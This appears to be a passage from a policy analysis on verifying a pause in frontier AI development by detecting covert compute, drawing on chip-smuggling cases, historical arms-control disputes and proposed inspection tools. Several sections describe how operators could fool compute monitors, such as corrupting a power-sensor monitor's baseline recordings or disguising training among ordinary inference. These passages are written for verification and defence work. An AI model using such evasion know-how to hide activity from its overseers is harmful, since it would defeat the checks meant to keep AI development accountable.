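An alarm with a 5% chance of going off at each count when nobody is diverting compute would miss most diversions of the size that Plan A expects. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but would soon cause so many false alarms that governments would ignore the alarm. Counting more often also produces more false alarms. At the same 5% rate, and if errors are unrelated from one count to the next, a yearly count would give a false alarm about once in twenty years, while a monthly count would have a 46% chance of giving at least one every year. But a yearly count could come many months after somebody had finished a hundred-day training run.

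The best level depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a flagged site is a hidden project, a response is worthwhile when

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss.

If a site has about a 4% chance of hiding a real project, a response makes sense only if missing a real project would be at least 22 times as bad as responding to an innocent site. That condition is easily met for a polite question, and probably for an inspection that takes a day. Using the same threshold for an air strike would be reckless. Even after two independent tests, a third of the targeted sites would be innocent.

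Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms to improve its chance of detecting theft, just as travelers accepted stricter airport screening after September 11, 2001. The comparison works for routine, low-burden checks. A passenger who sets off a metal detector loses a few minutes, and nobody concludes they are a terrorist. But a government that demanded entry to a rival's secret facility would be making a serious accusation, and the rival might respond by leaving the agreement.

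A missed violation may do far more harm in AI than in most other areas that governments monitor. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that during Plan A's long pause, companies and countries would keep accumulating chips while researchers published techniques that the rules barred anyone from using. A defector with enough chips could start using all those techniques almost at once, so a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. This does not contradict the estimate that a project with few chips would need more than a decade, because Forethought is mainly concerned with a defector that already has a great deal of compute. But it suggests that an overseer could tolerate fewer hidden chips as the pause went on.

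### Counting while the stock grows

The world's chip stock grows 2.5 times a year, or about 8% a month, which makes any fixed threshold hard to maintain. The stock grows by 1.5% in six days, so declarations a week older than the production figures would be enough to create a larger gap than the one Plan A expects. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, declarations could be 90 days old, and the stock would have grown by a quarter in that time. An overseer would have to compare production and declarations for the same date and treat chips in transit separately.

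A percentage threshold also becomes looser over time. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 220,000 chips, while one percent of the scenario's stock in 2029 would be 2 million, and better training methods would reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. A threshold set at a fixed number of chips would not grow with the stock, but it would soon be smaller than the error in the worldwide count.

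One advantage of growth is that old errors become a smaller share of the total. Suppose auditors had started recording every new chip at the factory at the end of 2025, but never knew the earlier stock of 22 million to better than 5%. After three more years of growth at the same rate, the earlier chips would be about 6% of the total, and the uncertainty about them only 0.3%. That would still be 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for eleven clusters of 100,000, so the overseer could not ignore the earlier chips. But it could apply a stricter standard to the new chips, whose serial numbers were recorded, and ask about any that went missing, while for the older ones it would have to settle for a statistical test and look for other evidence.

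The same reasoning favors counting by buyer or by site instead of worldwide. The chips missing from Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, amount to about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which is too little to distinguish from error in a worldwide count. But they were 37% of the company's imports. To explain the shortfall as a counting error, Megaspeed would have to show that Nvidia had overlooked more than a third of the chips Megaspeed had imported.

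## Could an accused party explain the anomaly away?

An accused party could explain away many anomalies for months or years. If it said a site belonged to a lawful secret program, other parties might never be able to disprove that using outside sensors. Claims about broken chips or bad bookkeeping are easier to refute, because an honest owner could easily prove them.

### Six explanations and how to test them

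| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | What the accused would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Classified but lawful program | A visit by inspectors with security clearance; proof of its budget and legal authority | That the program exists, where it is and how large it is |
| Commercial secrecy | An outside auditor's check of contracts and job logs | Customers, unreleased products, training methods |
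| Cryptocurrency mining | A look at the machines; records of the coins earned | Income and electricity costs |
| Scientific computing | Job logs; the type of arithmetic the chips perform | Unpublished research or, at a weapons laboratory, state secrets |
| Idle or broken chips | Serial numbers on the chips; power readings | Where the stock is |
| Accounting error | Invoices, customs forms and a recount | Ordinary business records |

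A claim of Bitcoin mining is easy to check. Mining uses specialized machines that cannot train AI models, so one visit would be enough. The claim also implies a certain income, which could be checked without a visit. A 130-megawatt site whose machines use 20 joules per trillion calculations could perform 6.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. In late 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners together performed about 10²¹ a second and earned 450 new coins a day. The site should therefore have earned about three coins a day, or nearly 300 over the hundred days of the worked example. The explanation can also go out of date, since several mining companies have converted their sites to AI.

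Scientific computing is harder to rule out because it can use the same chips as AI. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An inspector would need access to the chips to see the difference. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 processors of a type that can also train AI models, and draws about 30 megawatts. The US government publishes the machine's size and its main purpose, simulating nuclear weapons, but would be very unlikely to let a foreign inspector read the job logs.

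A refusal to provide proof is the strongest evidence of wrongdoing when proof would be easy to provide. Suppose that 5% of honest owners would refuse to let inspectors open their boxes of chips, and 90% of owners who had diverted some chips would refuse. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a diversion by 18, so an overseer who had put the probability at 4% should raise it to 43%. But suppose that 90% of lawful classified programs would refuse inspection, and so would every covert project. A refusal would then raise a 4% probability of a covert project to only 4.4%. A government with a covert project therefore has a strong incentive to call it classified.

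### Lawful secret compute already exists

An accused party could plausibly claim that the compute was for secret government work, because governments do run large amounts of secret compute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from May, describes a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for American intelligence agencies. Congress still had to approve it, but the administration was redirecting another $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

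At the worked example's price of $35,000 per H100, $9 billion would buy about 260,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the example cluster. The real number would differ because some of the money is for data centers with enough power and cooling, and newer chips provide more computing per dollar. According to the report, the agencies want the chips for testing and using companies' models, not for training their own, though the same chips could also train models.

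The agencies' classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones, and their networks never connect to the public internet. A chip there could not respond to a location check, so an overseer would list it with smuggled chips that had stopped responding. The suppliers could not explain the missing response either. Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic all declined to comment to the *Times* because the work is classified. Private contractors also have secret compute. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that AWS launched a cloud service for their classified work in June.

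The Chinese military is also buying AI chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of the military's published procurement documents, hundreds of which request advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 one military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, exactly the number the draft treaty on superintelligence would leave unregistered. Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that could provide older Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell how many American chips the military uses, and many of the documents require Chinese technology instead. Selling H100s to the laboratory without a license would break American law, but Beijing could still say that the laboratory's work is lawful under Chinese law.

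Companies keep sites secret for ordinary business reasons. When the American developer Applied Digital announced in January 2026 that it had started building a 430-megawatt AI data center, it gave the location only as a southern state. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 430 megawatts is enough to power about 330,000 H100s.

### Why more sensors might not settle it

A foreign intelligence agency could photograph a building, trace its chips, measure its power use and even recognize the pattern of activity typical of training without learning who authorized the work, what the model is for or whether an agreement allows it. These measurements depend on the equipment and the work it is doing, so a lawful classified training run and a forbidden one could produce identical readings if they used the same chips in the same way. Another sensor would make the agency more certain that the site existed and was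 training a model, but would not help it determine whether anyone had broken a rule.

This argument assumes that the rules allow some secret programs. The draft treaty on superintelligence does not exempt such programs from registration and monitoring, so an accused government that called its undeclared site "classified" would be admitting a violation. But under the treaty, the United States would have to open its intelligence agencies' new data centers to monitoring that China takes part in, or give them up. If both governments insisted on an exception for national security, either could use it to explain away a covert project.

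An agreement could also permit secret sites but forbid large training runs anywhere. Outside sensors would then be more useful, because the rhythm of training at a big enough site would itself suggest a violation. The sensors would still miss a covert project that used its chips to run thousands of AI agents on research, which from outside could look like an intelligence agency analyzing documents.

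One reply is that a lawful program should differ in scale from a dangerous one. Scale does help clear small sites, where training a frontier model would take far too long. It helps less with large sites, because $9 billion could buy enough hardware for a frontier training run. A secret site with several million chips would be hard to explain as ordinary intelligence work, but a covert AI project would not need to be that big.

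The timing of compute use may be more revealing. If an agency claims that it only runs finished models for its analysts, use should rise when the analysts are working or when a crisis breaks out. A hundred days at full load with the regular swings typical of training would contradict that claim. Constant load alone would not, because the agency could be processing intercepted messages overnight.

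Rivals may also detect a project by tracking researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Leading AI researchers are scarce, so a rival might notice if dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If so, a sudden move of researchers to a military site would stand out. However, a lawful military project would recruit the same people, and any project will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

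These clues are most useful once the accused has given a specific explanation. If the accused says "We run a chatbot for our analysts," an accuser can check what that implies, but "the work is classified" leaves almost nothing to check. An insider could reveal what the work was for, but the accuser might have to expose the insider to convince anyone else.

### Four earlier disputes

Governments have argued over ambiguous evidence of secret weapons programs before. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had previously recorded 41 double flashes, all from nuclear tests.

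The innocent explanation came from a panel of scientists that the White House convened under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel noticed that the satellite's two light sensors disagreed in a way that they had not during known explosions. In 1980 it concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. The Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, citing underwater sounds that fit an explosion. President Carter had already written in his diary that more and more scientists believed Israel had tested a bomb. Many specialists now think so too, but Israel has never confirmed it, and the US government has never formally accused anyone.

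The dispute over the anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk ended more clearly. At least 66 people died in the spring of 1979, and American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory making biological weapons, which a 1972 convention bans. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention allows defensive research, so the laboratory's existence did not prove them wrong. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, where the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others found it plausible.

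Tainted meat would usually have infected the gut, wherever people ate it, whereas airborne spores would have infected the lungs of people downwind. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then visited the city and in 1994 published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The false explanation had lasted thirteen years because only people with access to the city could test it.

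In the third dispute, the accused was probably telling the truth. On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests. American satellites had seen activity at the site, and some officials in Washington suspected a secret explosion. Russia said the tremor was an earthquake. Seismologists then located it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site, and found that a smaller tremor had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear.

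That dispute took less than three months to resolve, largely because scientists in several countries had their own seismic data and did not need Russia's permission to use it. Another reason was that the key measurement, location, could distinguish an earthquake from a test at the site. An accuser that has located a suspicious data center has no comparable measurement to distinguish a lawful program from a forbidden one.

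The United States made the opposite error with Iraq's aluminum tubes, rejecting an innocent explanation that was true. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes. CIA analysts believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but Energy Department specialists pointed out that the tubes matched those in the 81-millimeter artillery rockets Iraq already made. The American intelligence agencies adopted the CIA's view in October 2002 over the objections of the Energy and State Departments. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

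The IAEA investigated inside Iraq and reported in March that it had found no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators who searched Iraq afterwards also concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Inspectors had been able to test Iraq's explanation before the invasion, but the accusing government was not persuaded.

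### How expectations shape the reading

The analysts who suspected a centrifuge program thought rockets would not need such precisely made tubes, but Iraqi engineers wanted the precision because their rockets were inaccurate. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, so it was reasonable to distrust its explanations, but that history also made a true explanation very hard to establish.

A government that detects an anomaly may also have political reasons to accept an innocent explanation. Confirming a nuclear test in 1979 would have forced Carter to choose between punishing Israel, an ally, and visibly ignoring the test. The panel had a real technical reason to doubt the satellite, and its doubts may have been sincere, but its conclusion also spared Carter that choice.

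Unexplained compute would put officials under the same pressures. A president who had staked a reputation on an AI agreement would be tempted to accept that a gap was an accounting error, while political opponents of the agreement would be tempted to call it a covert project. A faction running an unauthorized project within the accused government could tell the country's leaders that the site was a routine military one, and those leaders might then deny the accusation in good faith. More data might not resolve the disagreement if each side trusted only the measurements that fit its view.

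### Where did Nvidia's chips go?

The dispute over Nvidia's chips is the closest current parallel, although it concerns illegal exports rather than a secret AI project. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He cited the weight of a Grace Blackwell system, nearly two tons, as a reason to doubt diversion, and senators later quoted this remark in a letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

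However, smugglers do not have to move a system in one piece. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. They said that smugglers had sent servers to data centers in permitted countries, taken them apart and brought the pieces into China. According to Gizmodo, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and that the idea seemed far-fetched, but that it would pursue any tip. DePue later found traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's models, which supports the claim that DeepSeek used them but does not show where they were.

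The two sides also disagreed about scale. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* summarized a Bloomberg investigation of Chinese plans for data centers that would use 115,000 restricted chips. American officials estimated that only about 25,000 were in China. Nvidia argued that asking for restricted GPUs online doesn't mean a company has built a data center, and a plan is indeed poor evidence of a working cluster. But the official estimate now looks much too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is uncertain, but it is almost nineteen times higher.

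Much of the argument came to focus on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 GPUs missing from its sites. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

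The explanation for the missing chips was that they were in storage. According to Crypto News Navigator, an Nvidia official said in late 2025 that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of stored chips matched the number missing, so the explanation could not be tested.

Some large chip flows that looked suspicious had a lawful explanation. Before the remote access rule, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad, and Megaspeed rented some to Alibaba, as Thairath noted. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a larger case, in which Aivres, a California server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years, including more than $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips.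 Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese group that the US government blacklisted in 2023, but the blacklist did not cover Aivres.

Critics were less willing to accept Nvidia's assurances after March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia what records supported its claims of "no evidence". The letter cites Commerce Department guidance on red flags, which are signs that a buyer may plan to divert goods. An exporter that proceeds with a sale despite a red flag that "cannot be explained or justified" risks being treated as if it had known of a violation. The guidance puts the burden of explanation on the exporter, which knows more about its customers than the government does.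 No similar rule applies to a foreign government with an unexplained data center.

In November, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that shipments had continued after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through other companies, so these shipments may have come through intermediaries. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates on November 23. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted this for months, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly noted that the decision belonged to Commerce. The blacklisting came seventeen months after the inspection, even though the suspect was a private company and Singapore was cooperating.

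Physical evidence appeared a week later. The server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). A single server can show that a smuggling route exists, but not how many chips have been smuggled through it.

Huang changed position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, and that he had learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. He therefore knew of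 it when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The open investigation was a reason to call the question unsettled, though it did not prove diversion.

AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. He said customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, so chips in storage were not suspicious in themselves. But Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Such a refusal should count heavily against an owner, because opening a box takes so little effort.

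Senators also questioned Jensen Huang's judgment because of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, which *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among the main subjects of the hearing. Jensen Huang denied giving her sensitive information about Nvidia. Even without that relationship, Nvidia had a commercial reason to believe a customer buying billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

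Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If inspectors could match the serial number of every imported chip to a chip in a rack or a box, they would disprove the accusation. Finding that tens of thousands were still missing would instead disprove the claim that those chips were in storage.

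## Can the trigger be made harder to dispute?

The trigger is harder to dispute if it is a failure to explain an anomaly rather than the anomaly itself. Even if two governments never agree on what a building is for, they can hardly dispute whether inspectors entered it by a set date. Enforcement would remain a problem, because a powerful government could openly miss the deadline and still refuse to switch anything off.

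### One case from notice to response

Suppose shared grid data shows an unregistered building drawing 130 megawatts, enough to run the 100,000 H100s in the worked example. A neutral technical body then handles the case on a fixed timetable. The timetable below is hypothetical, but most of its steps have precedents in arms control.

| Step | Deadline | One way the case could end here | FLOP the site could have performed by then |
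|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 1 | A grid operator finds that it counted a power line twice | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Private explanation | Day 4 | The government shows that the building is a Bitcoin mine | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Managed inspection begins | Day 7 | Inspectors confirm a lawful secret program | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Finding | Day 16 | The body declares the site explained, in violation or unexplained | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
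| Response | Day 19 | The owner shuts down the chips, or other members impose penalties | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

In the notice, the body tells the government which reading passed which threshold and what evidence would settle the matter. Once notified, the government must preserve the building's logs. The notice is private, so officials can admit a clerical error without embarrassment.

The government then has three days to choose an explanation, which determines how inspectors check it. If the government says the site is a Bitcoin mine, an inspector only has to look at the machines. If it says the work is classified, the case still moves to the next step. The government doesn't have to describe the work, but it must admit inspectors under rules that protect its secrets.

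The inspectors leave by day 14, and the body announces its finding two days later. If they ran out of time because their own equipment failed, they get one more week. If the owner kept them out or withheld the logs, the finding is "unexplained", which the agreement treats as a breach without requiring the body to prove that anybody trained a model.

The procedure also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a covert project. A refusal is weak evidence when nearly all lawful secret programs would refuse too. But suppose inspections protected secrets so well that only 10% of lawful programs refused them, while 90% of covert projects did. A refusal would then raise a 4% probability of a covert project to 27%. A covert project would still be less likely than not, so the refusal might justify a demand for a shutdown, but it would not justify an air strike.

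### North Korea's refusal

The closest precedent is the IAEA's dispute with North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea told the agency it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Chemical analysis suggested it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it might have had more than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, and samples from them might have settled the question. North Korea said both sites were military and unconnected with its nuclear program.

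On February 9, 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. Its board backed the demand on February 25 and asked for a report within a month. North Korea instead announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, but did not claim to know what was at the two sites.

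This settled the argument about whether North Korea had broken the rules, and the finding came only 51 days after the demand. But the finding did not stop the weapons program. The Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium facilities but postponed the special inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

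Even 51 days would be slow for an AI agreement, because the example cluster could perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took.

### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it?

China voted against the finding on North Korea, but the IAEA's board decides by majority, so China could not block it alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes inspections still harder to block. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused country must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival.

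These rules are strong, but Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that no challenge inspection had ever taken place, and none appears to have taken place since. Members did not demand one even of Syria, although the convention's investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Members relied on specially created investigations instead.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms from past arms control treaties. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator's patron is a great power. An accuser may also hold back for fear of exposing its intelligence sources, or of looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

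Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs votes in favor from 30 of a council's 51 members, so 22 members can block one by abstaining. The council must decide within 96 hours of a request, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The treaty is not yet in force, so nobody has used this procedure in a real case.

The chemical convention's voting rule suits unexplained compute better than the rule in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence. Under the convention, a government needs many allies to stop an inspection, while under the draft treaty the United States or China could block one alone. But no government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the convention, and a good voting rule doesn't help if nobody makes the first demand.

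Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let anomalies in compute data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They leave open how to calibrate the triggers. Frequent false alarms would be tolerable if each first led only to a private question, as in the timetable above. Automatic triggers would not help when the only evidence came from a spy, but a government could pass that evidence privately to the technical body, just as the United States gave the IAEA its photographs of North Korea.

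### How inspectors could check a secret program

The chemical convention lets a host protect its secrets through "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. A chemist can still take a useful sample under these restrictions, but an AI inspector in a room of logged-off computers would learn almost nothing except how many chips it contained. An AI agreement would therefore need different rules.

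The first safeguard could be a sealed declaration, which uses a cryptographic fingerprint called a hash. Anyone with a document can compute its hash, but it is practically impossible to reconstruct the document from the hash or write a different document that has the same hash.

1. Before any dispute, the government writes down a secret site's location, number of chips and permitted uses. It adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess against the fingerprint.
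2. It gives the neutral body only the fingerprint.
3. If monitoring later flags the site, the government shows the body the document, and the body checks that it matches.

A match proves that the government wrote the declaration before the accusation, but the declaration could still be false. A dishonest government could also file several versions and reveal whichever suited it. The agreement would have to limit the number of declarations and make governments state how many chips the declarations covered in total.

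Inspectors would then ask only questions both sides had agreed on, such as whether the building held more chips than declared or had run a training job above a certain size. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests should normally give only a yes or no answer, to reveal as little as possible. Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is correct without showing the data.

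The most detailed plan for making the trigger harder to dispute at a data center is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices on the network cables would record the AI servers' traffic and send inspectors only its fingerprints, while the owner kept the originals. The inspectors would later pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching records into an isolated computer in the building, which would re-run the work and release only the agreed answer. If one record in a thousand came from forbidden work, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

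This could reveal what outside sensors cannot, because the records include a model's inputs and outputs. Cankaya wants the system to detect even an approved model doing a forbidden task. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $35 million for the example cluster. Neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other, but guards and cameras would have to protect the devices.

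*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar system in which a site commits to a record of all its traffic and an auditor later checks samples in a private facility. Neither system can find an undeclared site. If someone else found one, there would be no earlier fingerprints to check, and the owner could stop any forbidden work before the devices arrived. Governments could reduce this problem by filing fingerprints of every secret site's job logs each week, without revealing the sites' locations.

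A simpler option is to restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart discuss limits on the speed of the connections between chips. An intelligence agency that only runs finished models might accept connections too slow for ordinary large-scale training, and then it would not need to show anyone its work. Such limits would become less reliable if developers learned to train frontier models with very little communication between chips. They also would not stop the agency from running thousands of AI agents.

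### How ready are the technical checks?

In late 2026, inspectors could count chips and install cameras as soon as a government let them in, as Scher and Thiergart point out. The tools for checking what those chips compute are still in laboratories and small pilots.

The newest result, from November 24, is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson attached a current sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers). Kimpson then programmed a monitor to raise an alarm when the current stopped resembling those recordings. The monitor needed no examples of training, so nobody had to predict how a cheater would disguise training.

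The main test included 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between periods of permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, monitors on 100,000 chips would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would then have to watch a small sample of chips or look for alarms on many chips at once.

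An operator could defeat the monitor by corrupting the recordings used to set its alarm level. In one experiment, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training completely. It still behaved normally during permitted work and recognized undisguised training, so it would have passed if inspectors had tested it by running undisguised training. Inspectors would need to be sure what the chip was doing while they made the recordings.

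Gargiulo and Kulp used examples to train software to recognize AI training, then tested the software against four disguises. The most effective disguise scattered small updates to the model among ordinary answers. It reduced detection to 48–88%, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during each update brought detection back to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The detection method would probably also require continuous monitoring on site.

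Recognizing the type of computing work is easier than measuring the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator can hide, because the operator can change the energy each operation takes by altering the number format, the data or the chip's voltage. Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty considerably by re-running the declared work and measuring how much energy it needs.

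Systems that re-run work are at the pilot stage. The hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which covers one rack of H200s, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a separate testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support this kind of work.

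Much of the engineering still has to be done, and security features inside the chips do not remove the need for it. The documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo rated most of the 17 areas of work needed for its approach as not started or not on track. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting organized by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes confidential computing as not yet practical for the largest models and weak against physical attacks. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) sees promise in the secure areas of chips but doubts whether governments could accept the assumptions behind their security.

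An inspection today would therefore depend on chip counts, cameras, interviews and the owner's logs. These could show that a building held 5,000 chips instead of 100,000, but they could not reliably show what the chips had been used for if a skilled operator wanted to hide it.

### Error or malice?

Even with better tools, results will sometimes not match the owner's records. Cankaya calls the difficulty of explaining such a mismatch the attribution problem. The cause may be hidden work, a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory, or a fault in the checking software, and the mismatch itself does not show which. The checks deter nobody if the owner can always blame a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating will lead to false accusations that soon destroy the agreement.

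Cankaya concludes that the two sides must first test the system to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. They must then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that reliably attributes the fault to technical error or malice. They must do this before a mismatch occurs, because afterwards each side would favor the procedure most likely to support its own account.

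Suppose testing shows random faults in one record per million. Inspectors check 10,000 records at a new site and find five mismatches. Random faults would produce five or more mismatches in fewer than one in a trillion such samples. A software bug could still have affected all five, so the inspectors re-run the records on different equipment. If the mismatches persist, they ask for the site's code and logs, and then for access to the machines.

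Cankaya does not specify what the investigations should involve and asks specialists what they could borrow from weapons inspections. Some cases probably won't end in a clear verdict, since some evidence will be damaged or missing. The parties could agree on a default for those cases, such as requiring the owner to replace the faulty equipment and repeat the work under supervision. This would prevent a dishonest owner from using the same excuse indefinitely, though an honest owner would lose some time and money.

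### Shared data and thresholds

The two sides will find it easier to agree on an explanation if they start from the same measurements. Independent seismic data did much to settle the 1997 dispute over a supposed Russian nuclear test. The test-ban treaty's network of 337 monitoring facilities gives all members a common record. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar network for AI that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and data that operators volunteer.

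They would give the network to a new international organization, whose findings would be harder for a government to dismiss as political. That would be unusual for an agreement between only two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms, while international inspectors did the work in almost half of the multilateral ones. If the United States and China chose to inspect each other, as is traditional, each would be judging evidence against its rival.

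A shared network would also depend partly on meters that the accused government controlled, so each side would want to keep monitoring with its own satellites. Several American-Soviet treaties banned interference with such monitoring, and some banned deliberate concealment. An AI agreement could do the same, so that a government that disguised a data center as a warehouse would be in breach whatever it used the chips for.

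Governments should also choose thresholds before they know which sites will exceed them. Once a suspicious building has appeared, an argument about the threshold becomes an argument about that building. Before then, each government has to consider that it might be the accuser or the accused. Choosing early is an imperfect safeguard, because governments know something about their own plans. American officials who were buying $9 billion of chips for intelligence agencies would know that a low threshold might expose them.

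The parties could test a proposed threshold on old, anonymized data to see how many innocent sites it would flag. They would also have to agree in advance how the threshold should change as the world's chip stock grew and training methods improved. If the threshold were published, a cheater could keep sites small enough to avoid being flagged, so inspectors would still need to visit some smaller sites at random.

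### Matching the response to the evidence

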